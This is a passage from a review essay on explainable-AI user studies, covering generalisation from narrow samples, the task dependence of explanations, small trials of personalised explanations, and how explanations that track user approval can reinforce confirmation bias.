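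Narrow samples are fine if researchers limit their conclusions accordingly, but 70.1% of the 107 studies made at least one claim about people or users in general. These studies did not have significantly more diverse samples than the others. Of all 206 papers, 93.7% showed no sign that the researchers had considered whether cultural differences might limit their results.

An earlier review by the same researchers, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023), covered 220 studies. It found general claims in 68.2% of them and no reason given for the sample size in 88.2%. Of the 152 studies that presented their participants as lay users, 70.4% showed no sign of checking whether any had a technical background. The two reviews used the same literature search, so neither review independently confirms the other.

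The figures for general claims include any paper with even one sentence such as "users prefer" (but not "users preferred"), even if the rest of the paper was more careful. Some of these papers may only have been loosely worded. The figures for sampling don't have this problem.

Peters and Carman give a reason to think that culture might change which explanations work. In psychological studies, people in the United States tended to explain behaviour by someone's character or beliefs, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to roles, norms and circumstances. For example, the first group might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and the second that she helps because it is her job.

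Explanations of AI mostly resemble the first kind. One learning app in Peters and Carman's review tells students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. They suggest comparing this with a version that says the exercise suited most other students at that level. However, the psychological studies were about explaining people, and none of the 206 papers had tested whether the difference also applies to explanations of AI. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether these explanations transfer between cultures.

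The same caution applies to the studies of traits. Nimmo and colleagues recruited only people living in countries where most people speak English, so their suggestion that lay users are much alike may not hold elsewhere.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The image study also shows how much the task matters, although it dates from 2021 and its classifier is now old. Besides ImageNet, the researchers tested lay people on photos of 120 dog breeds, using the same classifier and types of explanation.

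On ordinary ImageNet photos, a simple rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and the best heatmap raised this to 88.8%. On ordinary dog photos, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. Only people who saw similar photos did better than the rule, at 82.9%.

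Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could contribute on ImageNet because they already knew many of the objects. Few of them could tell similar dog breeds apart, and a heatmap that highlights a dog's body doesn't show which features distinguish its breed from another.

Even similar photos did not help with adversarial dog photos. Both heatmaps and similar photos tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong label, and people did best with the confidence score alone. The similar photos often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the real one, which made the wrong label seem right.

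How much a heatmap helped users did not depend on how well it described the classifier, either. One type of heatmap ignored the classifier and marked whatever object stood out in the photo. Across all the ImageNet photos, its users were right 72.1% of the time, almost the same as the 72.6% for GradCAM users. A faithful explanation is therefore not always more useful than one that contains no information about the model.

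### What the person lacks

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a general account of why an explanation helps with one task and not another. They treat the explanation as information for a decision and ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do with it.

An explanation computed from a case and the model's prediction contains no new information about the case, so it can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can only help people who don't fully use the information they have, and its value depends on what they miss.

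To measure this, let $R_X$ be the accuracy an ideal decision-maker could reach from the full case, and $R_A$ the accuracy they could reach if they saw only a person's unaided decision. Let $R_{A,Z}$ be their accuracy if they saw that decision and the explanation. Then

$$\text{room for improvement}=R_X-R_A,\qquad \text{new information in the explanation}=R_{A,Z}-R_A.$$

A more accurate explanation can be less useful if the person already does the task well. Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake, and a person correctly judges whether a review is fake 60% of the time. An explanation points to the right answer 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. An ideal decision-maker who had both would follow the explanation whenever it disagreed with the person and be right 70% of the time, so the explanation adds 10 percentage points. Now suppose the person judges whether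 product reviews are positive, half of them are, and the person is right 90% of the time. An explanation that points to the right answer 85% of the time adds nothing, because the ideal decision-maker would follow the person whenever the two disagreed.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two existing experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect deceptive hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations changed people's accuracy as follows:

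| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | LIME heatmap of words | +10 points |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 points |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

People were poor at detecting deception without help. Their decisions achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that the text made possible, and the heatmaps and similar reviews contained useful information that people had not used. For sentiment, almost none of the explanations contained anything people had not already worked out.

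The effect of the randomly highlighted words is harder to explain. They contained no information about whether a review was genuine, yet they raised accuracy nearly as much as the LIME heatmap, and the margins of error overlap. Guo and colleagues allow for explanations that help people get more out of the text itself, and highlighting of any kind may have made participants read more carefully. If so, inattention as well as a lack of information had limited their accuracy, and much of the LIME heatmap's benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

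Guo and colleagues also applied the method only after the results were known. They say it would have predicted the failure on sentiment, which is plausible, but two experiments with different participants and systems are a weak test. In a better test, researchers would measure people's unaided decisions on several new tasks and predict where explanations will help before showing any.

Explanations may look ineffective on average because their effects vary between tasks. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. They could still have helped greatly in some tasks and made no difference, or even done harm, in others.

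A dog breeder and a lay person also lack different information about the same photo, so an explanation that helps one may add nothing for the other. Age and personality are at best indirect signs of what someone lacks, which may be why they predict so little, although neither Nimmo and colleagues nor Cau and Spano tested this possibility. A trial of personalised explanations could instead start by finding which cases each person gets wrong without help.

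### How readers stretch an explanation

Users also generalise too far. Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four types of explanation for models that predict disease risk (*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*). Each model was a logistic regression or a small decision tree, simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that every explanation was faithful and that any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

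For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed. The other was about something related that it left open, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could conclude from the chart that glucose mattered most, but they could not tell whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the risk.

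Another explanation, a decision surface, mapped how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed. It did not show that these two were the most important for that person, since the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. The percentages marked "about" follow from the researchers' regression:

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left open |
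|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Overall importance of each input | 68% | about 20% |
| Changes that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four types, people did worse than that on questions the explanation didn't answer, so they were drawing conclusions rather than guessing at random. The format may have encouraged this, since some people are reluctant to answer that they can't tell.

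Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The table only partly supports this. The two clearest types of explanation had the lowest scores in the last column, but the model itself was hard to understand and scored only slightly higher. Most of the contrast comes from the explanations that described changes to the prediction.

Participants who better understood what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what could not be concluded from them. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly said they could not tell.

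## Trials of explanations fitted to the individual

Knowing that some people understand an explanation less well than others is not enough to work out what would help them. Researchers can test whether personalisation helps by running a trial that gives some participants personalised explanations and others non-personalised ones, and comparing how the two groups do.

### Why the control group matters

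Some trait studies test a system with and without explanations, rather than only comparing people who all see the same explanation. Researchers then check whether the explanations help people with a certain trait more than others, a method Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*. One such study found that people with a low need for cognition felt more confident about their playlists when a music recommender explained its suggestions.

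Such a result suggests a rule for personalising explanations, but the rule could still fail in use, for example if the system misjudges a user's trait. Conati and colleagues report predicting need for cognition from eye movements with 67% accuracy, and only after most of the task was over. At that accuracy, a third of users would have received the wrong version. A trial tests the whole procedure, including such mistakes.

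What a trial shows depends on what the control group receives. In the earlier example of highlighted words and similar comments, highlighted words suited everyone in one scenario, while older users needed similar comments in the other. If half the users are young and half are old, the average scores are:

| What users receive | Highlighted words suit everyone | Needs differ |
|---|---|---|
| The best type for each user | 10 | 11.5 |
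| The best single type for all | 10 | 10.5 |
| A random type | 9 | 10.25 |

In the first scenario, all users need the same type of explanation, yet personalised explanations beat random ones by a point, only because the system has learned which type is better. Only a comparison with the best single type can show that fitting explanations to individuals is worthwhile. Another good control is an explanation fitted to someone else, which Munduku and Negre used when they reordered sentences about recommended outings.

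### Choosing among 92 models of bicycle demand

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues personalised the model itself. They trained 92 additive models to predict demand for rental bicycles. An additive model sums the separate effects of its inputs, so people can read it as a set of curves, such as one showing how rentals rise and fall over the day. The models differed in which inputs they left out, how many pairs of inputs they treated jointly, how detailed their curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. All were about equally accurate, with an R² of at least 0.83, and such a group of models is called a Rashomon set.

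The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience and played managers at a fictional bicycle company. They looked at several models and rated from 1 to 7 how helpful each was for drawing insights. For 53 participants, an algorithm then used their ratings to choose one of 92 models for each of them. The other 55 each received one of the 92 at random. Everyone wrote five insights for the company based on their model.

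The algorithm was a contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines has to decide how often to play the one that has paid best so far and how often to try the others. Thompson sampling, the method used here, keeps a probability distribution for the value of each option. Before each choice, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It then uses the result to update that option's distribution.

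For example, suppose the estimated appeal of simple models to one user is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate for detailed models is 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.6, because the user has rated few of them. If both distributions are normal, the algorithm shows a detailed model about 32% of the time. If more ratings leave that estimate at 0.1 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.2, the share falls to about 14%. So the algorithm explores a lot at first, and later mostly shows what the user seems to like.

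In the experiment, the algorithm counted ratings above a cut-off as +1 and the rest as −1. It learned a weight for each level of the four settings, so a rating of one model also changed the estimates for other models that shared any of its settings.

Personalisation made no clear difference to insight scores. Insights could score up to six points for being specific, relevant to the company and analytically complex. They averaged 1.82 points in the personalised group and 1.88 in the control group (p = 0.66). The margin of error on the difference is between 0.2 and 0.5 points, depending on how similar each person's five insights were, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

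The groups did not differ significantly in how useful or easy to use they found their models, or in how much effort the models took to understand. The difference closest to significance was in perceived helpfulness (p = 0.053), but the paper does not report which group gave the higher ratings.

### Did the users have distinct needs?

Rosenberger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users have distinct needs, partly because the 53 people in the personalised group ended up with 44 different models. But random choice would have produced nearly as many. A given model has a 91/92 chance of being missed by one random draw, and a chance of $(91/92)^{53}$, or about 56%, of being missed by all 53. The expected number of different models is therefore

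$$92\left(1-\left(\frac{91}{92}\right)^{53}\right)\approx 40.$$

The standard deviation is about 2.4, so 44 or more would occur roughly one time in ten. The count shows that the algorithm did not settle on one option for everyone, but not whether users had different tastes or the algorithm was responding to noise in their ratings.

The researchers also show that the algorithm's uncertainty fell as users gave more ratings. This is weak evidence too, because in models of this kind uncertainty shrinks with every rating, even if users rate at random.

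A third, more direct piece of evidence is the information gain, $1-H$, which the researchers calculated for each user and each level of a setting. $H$ is the entropy of the user's +1 and −1 ratings at that level, which is 1 if the ratings are evenly split and 0 if they are all the same. A user who always approves of models with three pairs of inputs therefore has an information gain of 1 for that level. The researchers treat 0 as the value for someone who rates by tossing a coin, and report that real users scored higher.

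However, a coin gives 0 on average only after a very large number of tosses. With few ratings, they often agree by luck:

| Ratings of one level | Average information gain from a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

If a user rated 12 models, for example, each level of a four-level setting would get about three ratings, and random answers would give an average of about 0.31. The paper describes no correction for this and does not state how many models each user rated.

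The measure also gives the maximum score to someone who finds every model helpful, even though that person has not distinguished between them. The researchers set the cut-off using a preliminary study with 30 people, which should have made this less common.

The ratings were probably not pure noise, because almost everyone disliked models in which only the wind speed curve had to keep going in one direction. But users shared that preference, so it supports avoiding such models for everyone. To test for individual tastes, the researchers could shuffle each person's ratings among the models that person saw and check whether the real information gain exceeds the shuffled one. A better test, as with ML-PIE, would be to run the whole procedure twice with the same people and check whether each person's two models are unusually alike.

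### A simulated self-driving car

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) measured separately which explanations people liked and how well they recognised a system's errors. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with the important areas highlighted.

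About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these cited something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers had told participants beforehand to do the opposite of any suggestion explained this way. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed.

In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular type of explanation and led to less overreliance than pictures. Decision trees were the least popular, but people who used them made fewer mistakes in a row. People did not necessarily do best with the type they liked most, so a system that followed their preferences could have led them to make more mistakes.

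The researchers therefore designed a method that balances the two. After each junction, participants said whether they wanted more explanations of the same type. For each type, the method counts the negative answers $x_-$, the positive answers $x_+$ and the total $x$, and calculates

$$v=-\frac{x_-\,x/x_+}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of types with at least one negative answer. A standard function called softmax turns these values into probabilities, so that types with more negative answers appear less often. The method then does the same with wrong and right turns instead of answers. This gives one set of probabilities based on preference, $d_P$, and another based on performance, $d_T$. It combines them as

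$$d_B=\lambda d_P+(1-\lambda)d_T.$$

A neural network sets $\lambda$ by predicting which way the participant will turn. If it gives a 90% probability to the correct direction, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and preference dominates. If it gives a 90% probability to a wrong direction, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and performance dominates.

For example, suppose someone has seen each type ten times. They gave two negative answers about sentences, five about trees and four about pictures, but took three wrong turns with sentences, one with trees and four with pictures. The probabilities of the next explanation are then:

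| Type | Preference only | Performance only | Balanced, right turn likely | Balanced, wrong turn likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 75% | 23% | 70% | 28% |
| Decision tree | 6% | 66% | 12% | 60% |
| Picture | 19% | 10% | 18% | 11% |

This user would mostly see the sentences they like, but would usually get a decision tree when a mistake seemed likely.

In the main trial, each of 60 participants used the balanced method and one alternative:

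| Alternative | People | Overreliance with the balanced method | Liking of the balanced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random types | 12 | Lower (p = 0.03) | Higher afterwards (p = 0.04) |
| Preference only | 12 | Lower (p = 0.02) | Lower during the task (p = 0.02) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

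Following people's preferences thus earned more positive answers during the task but led to more overreliance. Participants who used that method also took longer routes, and they did not seem to appreciate it more when the researchers asked afterwards how well each method had respected their preferences. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared more about reaching the goal than getting the explanations they had asked for.

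The last row is the most important for personalisation. The balanced method did not significantly improve on giving everyone sentences, which were the best single type in the first study. Its advantage over random types could have come simply from showing fewer pictures. The researchers conclude that the balanced method will not do worse than the best type in a new setting, but 12 people are too few to establish that. They estimated that they would have needed more than 240 participants overall to detect the kinds of differences they saw. Of the 20 significance tests they ran across the four comparisons, five were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, when about one would be expected by chance.

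Some participants followed a suggestion they recognised as wrong because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped the direct route would be open this time. Overreliance therefore did not always result from misreading an explanation.

The method would also be hard to use outside a simulation. Counting wrong turns and setting $\lambda$ requires the correct direction, and an assistant that had this information could just recommend that direction. The method is better suited to training exercises, where the designers know the answers.

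### Films and cameras

In much older trials, too, greater satisfaction did not always come with better decisions. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) reports four experiments with staff and students, three about films and one about digital cameras. Participants first entered their preferences. One group then read personalised descriptions, which mentioned, for example, a favourite actor or the camera features they considered most important. Another group read descriptions whose features did not depend on the participant, which for cameras were always price, brand and type.

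Participants rated how much they expected to like each item on a seven-point scale. They rated it again after reading reviews on Amazon or, in the last experiment, after watching a short film. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the better the description had helped them judge the item. Each cell gives the non-personalised result first:

| Experiment | Average gap | Satisfaction with the explanation | No opinion about the item |
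|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 1.14 / 1.40 | 2.50 / 3.09 | 7.2% / 3.1% |
| Films, second | 0.96 / 1.33 | 2.72 / 3.31 | 4.3% / 15.2% |
| Cameras | 1.14 / 1.88 | 2.38 / 3.27 | 16.7% / 1.6% |
| Short films | 1.78 / 1.69 | 3.51 / 3.21 | 7.0% / 11.4% |

The results were clearest for cameras, where people were significantly more satisfied with personalised descriptions but significantly worse at predicting their later opinion. In the first film experiment, only the difference in satisfaction was significant. The pattern was reversed for the short films, though not significantly. Many of these films featured actors and directors whom participants had never heard of, so a personalised description often contained little more than an unfamiliar name.

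The camera result may partly reflect how Tintarev and Masthoff measured the gap. They left out cases where someone had no opinion after reading the description, which were much more common with non-personalised descriptions. If each of those cases counted as a gap of 3, the averages would be about 1.45 without personalisation and 1.90 with it. If each counted as 6, the largest possible gap, both averages would be about 1.95. Tintarev and Masthoff considered both corrections but rejected them because nobody knows what these people would have answered.

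Cautious ratings also look better on this measure, because a camera rating of 4 can be wrong by at most three points, while a 7 can be wrong by six. Personalised descriptions may have encouraged stronger opinions, such as high hopes for a film in which a favourite actor turned out to have a minor role. The later camera ratings were not based on using the cameras, and 326 of the 370 Amazon reviews were positive.

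Language models have since made it easy to write a different explanation for every user, but newer trials often leave out the second rating. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) compared generic and personalised explanations of film recommendations in an experiment with 759 people, and in a replication with 140 people and a different language model. In both, people considered the personalised explanations more persuasive, transparent and trustworthy, and were more willing to watch the films. The explanations may have helped people recognise films they would enjoy, or they may have been good advertising. Only asking people again after they had seen the films could distinguish the two.

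### Hints from a tutoring system

The best evidence that personalisation can improve learning comes from a tutoring system for computer science students. The system teaches an algorithm for problems in which several choices have to fit together, such as making a timetable. When a student seems to be struggling, it gives a hint and can explain why it chose that hint.

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) compared students with and without access to these explanations. Less conscientious students learned more with the explanations, while more conscientious students learned less. The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow hints without being given a reason, whereas others need one first. They propose encouraging less conscientious students to read the explanations and perhaps withholding them from more conscientious students.

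In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tested the first half of this proposal on 39 students with below-median conscientiousness and need for cognition. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If they closed it within 27 seconds, a message asked whether they were sure. The other 16 had to click a button to see the same explanations.

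The researchers excluded three students in the first group who never received a hint. The remaining students looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the control group. The automatic opening probably accounts for most of the difference, since seven of the ten students who saw the message closed the explanation anyway.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

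$$\text{learning gain}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score before}}.$$

The average gain was 0.7 in the personalised group and 0.2 in the control group. A student who improved from 10 to 17 out of 20 would have a gain of 0.7, and one who improved from 10 to 12 would have a gain of 0.2.

This effect, nearly three standard deviations, is very large for a change in how a window opens. Its size is more surprising because the explanations described how the tutor chose its hints, not the algorithm that the students had to learn. The researchers point out that students who looked at the explanations for longer also learned more, with a correlation of 0.5, but they calculated this across both groups together. One group both looked for longer and learned more, so the two measures would be correlated even if looking for longer made no difference to learning.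 Another team should repeat the trial with more students before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

The trial also lacked a group of highly conscientious students. Opening the explanations automatically was better than hiding them behind a button for the students it tested, but the trial does not show that other students need something different. The evidence for that still comes from the 2019 study. A complete test would randomly assign students of each kind to one of the two versions.

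Bahel and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Hostetter and colleagues, in which a tutor gave different one-sentence reasons for its suggestions to students who wanted to learn and students who wanted to finish quickly. These personalised reasons improved learning too.

### Liking, learning and deciding

The outcomes that improved were mostly the ones that the designers had fitted the explanations to:

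| Trial | What the explanations were fitted to | Liking | Learning or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* | Ratings of helpfulness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Silva and colleagues, preference only compared with balanced | Requests for more of the same type | More positive answers during the task | More overreliance |
| Tintarev and Masthoff, cameras | Features that users called important | More satisfied | Less accurate expectations |
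| Bahel and colleagues | Traits linked to attention and learning | Trend towards more confusion and distraction | Larger learning gains |

The trials are small and differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only a hypothesis. It is plausible because users can easily say whether they like an explanation but often can't tell whether it is helping them. In the tutoring trial, the students who found the explanations distracting may have been the ones who learned from them.

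None of the trials in the table measured how well people understood the AI system itself. The bicycle trial scored insights about customers, and the tutoring trial tested knowledge of the algorithm being taught. Students with the personalised version did report understanding the hints better, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict what the tutor would do next. The car trial came closest, since participants had to recognise when the assistant was wrong, but the researchers had already told them how to do this. In the ML-PIE trials, people were only asked which formulas they preferred.

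### Easy tasks and short sessions

Supporters of personalisation can reply that these trials were too easy and too short to show its benefits. Rosenberger and colleagues point out that their models had at most five inputs, that additive models may be easy for everyone to read, and that experienced managers may do well with any version. Both groups rated their models' usefulness at almost 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

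This explains the ratings better than it explains the insights, which averaged less than 2 points out of 6 and so had plenty of room to improve. But most participants only described the curves, so the scores may not have measured how well they understood the relationships behind the curves. A harder task with a better test could still reveal a benefit. The tutoring trial fits this argument, since it involved difficult material, lasted up to two and a half hours and found the largest effect.

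The versions may also have been too similar. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model explained plans to AI experts, subject experts or non-experts, and other people guessed which audience each explanation was for. In a construction example, they were right 49.8% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. They recognised explanations for non-experts only 36.7% of the time, and in an agricultural example only 23.3%. If readers can hardly tell a personalised explanation from the others, a trial is unlikely to find that it helps.

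Longer use would give a bandit algorithm more ratings to learn from, but it could also make the explanations less effective. In the tutoring trial, students looked at the first page for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for no more than about 5 seconds from the fourth time on. Bahel and colleagues suggest the tutor should stop opening explanations automatically once a student loses interest.

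## Experiments on users' beliefs: how explanations can carry bias

A system that gives users the explanations they like may end up favouring explanations that match what they already believe. Suppose users approve or reject each explanation, or pick the better of two as in ML-PIE, and the system then shows more of the kind they approve. Let $a$ be the extra approval an explanation gets for being faithful, and $b$ the extra approval it gets for fitting the user's beliefs. A faithful explanation that fits those beliefs gets both, so the system will learn to show it. But if the faithful explanation contradicts the user's beliefs and $b$ is larger than $a$, the system will learn to show an unfaithful explanation that fits them.

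For example, suppose a user approves 30% of explanations that are unfaithful and contradict their beliefs. Faithfulness adds 20 percentage points and agreement adds 40. This user values faithfulness, but less than agreement, so they approve 50% of faithful explanations that contradict their beliefs and 70% of unfaithful ones that fit. In practice the effect of faithfulness, $a$, may be close to zero because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it.

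This becomes a loop if agreeable explanations also strengthen the user's beliefs, since the next approvals will then depend on those beliefs even more.

This can go wrong even when the user's beliefs are true. Those beliefs are usually about the world, such as what makes people repay loans, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. A user who is right about the world can therefore reject an accurate description of a model that is wrong about it.

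### A refusal with the postcode left out

Suppose a bank's model adds up the contributions of three inputs and approves a loan if the total is above zero. For one applicant, income contributes +0.30, debt −0.20 and postcode −0.35. The total is −0.25, so the model refuses the loan.

The loan officer who reviews the refusal thinks postcodes are irrelevant and has rejected earlier explanations that mentioned them. The system therefore hides the postcode from this explanation. The two remaining contributions add up to +0.10, so the officer sees reasons for approval but not the input that decided the case.

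An attentive officer might notice that these numbers don't fit a refusal. The same mismatch appears whenever the hidden input changed the decision, because the other inputs together must then favour the opposite decision. But if the system lists only the reasons against the applicant, the officer sees only "debt", which looks like a good reason. They might advise the applicant to pay some of it off. Even if that brought the contribution of debt to zero, the total would still be −0.05 and the model would refuse again.

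The officer may well be right that the postcode shouldn't matter, which is a reason to show it, because the model's use of it is a fault. A colleague who thinks people from certain neighbourhoods don't pay their debts would approve of explanations that mention the postcode, so the system would keep showing it, and the colleague would take it as confirmation. Neither officer would learn from the other's explanation that the system had adapted to them.

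### Filtering explanations by what people find relevant

People also normally leave things out when they explain. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective Explanations* that a fatal car accident can have a few dozen causes, but people mention only some of them. They are more likely to bring up an unexpected lane change than a speed of 75 mph on a highway. Software that highlights every influential word or input leaves the user to do this sorting. Lai and colleagues therefore built a system that predicts which parts of an explanation people will consider relevant and plays down the rest.

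They tested it on film reviews. A language model judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that had contributed most. The researchers trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. Participants then judged 20 reviews with the model's help, chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them.

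The first study, with 118 people, used a filter fitted to each person. One group wrote down the words they considered important in ten sample reviews. Another group saw the words that LIME had highlighted in those reviews and agreed or disagreed with each. For both groups, a small statistical model learned from each person's answers and greyed out the highlights that person would probably find irrelevant. A third group gave no input and saw the ordinary highlights.

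People with a personal filter found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they did not make significantly better decisions. The group that had written down words tended to be less accurate and to follow the AI's mistakes more often, though neither difference was significant.

Their input was part of the problem. They gave only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones, and their filters often greyed out "best" and "like". People in the other group approved about 52 words each, but "bad" was still among the words their filters greyed out most. Lai and colleagues also blame their own choice of reviews, since all participants saw the same 20 and made most of their mistakes on two of them.

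People in the group that could disagree with highlighted words tended to reject words that pointed against a review's overall verdict, even when the highlight's colour correctly marked them as doing so. In a glowing review that called the music dreadful, for example, someone might reject "dreadful". Lai and colleagues considered these rejections unreliable and did not use them to train the filters. The rejections are still a small piece of evidence about the approval loop, because a system trained on them could have learned to leave out words that pointed against its own conclusions.

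The second study, with 161 people, replaced the personal filters with a single one, trained on the majority view of the people who had agreed or disagreed with words in the first study. When the researchers drew new reviews at random for each participant, the shared filter helped:

| | Ordinary highlights | Shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
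| Followed the AI when it was right | about 94% | about 95% |

The last row follows from the other figures and the even split between right and wrong predictions. Nearly all of the improvement came from reviews that the AI had classified wrongly, which would be far less common in ordinary use. At the AI's usual accuracy of 85%, the same behaviour would raise the share of correct decisions from about 88% to about 91%. On the 20 reviews from the first study, the shared filter made no significant difference to decisions.

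The filter probably worked because most people know which words make a review positive. When the model relied on a word like "this" or "to", it was usually making a mistake, and greying the word out made the mistake easier to see. Among reviews the model misjudged, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Lai and colleagues doubt the benefit would carry over to tasks that the people giving input know little about.

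They also warn of a basic tension between selecting what an explanation shows and being faithful to the model, so they greyed words out instead of removing them. In the loan example, a greyed-out postcode would still show its −0.35, so the officer could see that the model had used something they considered irrelevant. They call for research on when selection leaves out something important. They add that people with less time or expertise may give poorer input and so get poorer explanations, that a panel may not represent the people who use its filter, and that developers might misrepresent users on purpose.

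The same information about a user can also help them find faults in a model. Lai and colleagues propose asking the user which inputs the model should not use, then highlighting those inputs. An officer who answered "postcode" would see postcode highlighted. The researchers did not test this version, but it shows that a system can take a user's beliefs into account without choosing explanations that match them.

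### What people keep from an explanation

Explanations can also reinforce bias when everyone receives the same ones, because readers may take in more of the information that fits what they already believe. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this in two experiments, one with 607 members of the public and one with 153 property experts.

In the first experiment, participants decided whether to invest 10 units of money with a series of borrowers. They got 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They first judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 others with an AI's predictions, and finally the original ten again without help. During the middle stage, one group also saw LIME explanations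 of the predictions.

Bauer and colleagues used regression to estimate how much weight participants gave each trait. The changes below are those due to the explanations, as a percentage of the trait's original weight:

| Trait | Participants' original view | LIME explanations | Change while seeing explanations | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | A bad sign | A strong bad sign | +240% | +149% |
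| Patience | A good sign | A strong good sign | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | The most important trait | Almost irrelevant | −45% | Not significant |

While participants could see the explanations, they weighed all three traits more as the explanations did. Afterwards, they kept the changes that supported their original views and went back to relying on agreeableness. People who had seen only predictions did not significantly change how they weighed any trait in the final stage.

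This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's beliefs more readily than information that contradicts them. But with only three traits, other explanations are possible. For example, it may be easier to remember that something matters than that it doesn't.

The explanations also made decisions worse. In the middle stage, people with explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people with predictions alone. The gap was about the same in the final stage (56.5% and 62.7%). Much of the gap involved decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the others. Yet these borrowers repaid about as often as other borrowers (77.4% and 79.8%).

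The loss of accuracy may be specific to this game. Almost four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the AI, whose accuracy was 69.3%. Anything that made participants more doubtful of borrowers was therefore likely to lower their accuracy. In a task where most borrowers defaulted, the same distrust of competitive people might have raised it.

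### Confident experts

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. The property experts estimated how much three features added to or took off an apartment's price per square metre: whether it was in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether it had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. They then priced eight apartments with no AI, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations, and afterwards re-estimated the three effects.

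Experts who had seen explanations changed their estimates by €299 on average, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups. For the experts with explanations, the researchers fitted a regression that amounts to

$$\text{new belief}\approx 0.49\times\text{old belief}+w\times\text{explanation},$$

plus adjustments for the expert and the apartment. The weight $w$ was 0.30 when the explanation contradicted the old belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and 0.47 when it agreed. An explanation that a feature adds €600 would thus add about €180 to the new estimate of an expert who had thought the feature lowered the price, and about €280 to that of an expert who had already thought it raised the price.

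The difference came mainly from beliefs the experts had been confident about. For these, $w$ was 0.15 when the explanation disagreed and 0.45 when it agreed. For less confident beliefs, agreement made no significant difference. The sample of confident beliefs is small, with 222 estimates from at most 59 experts.

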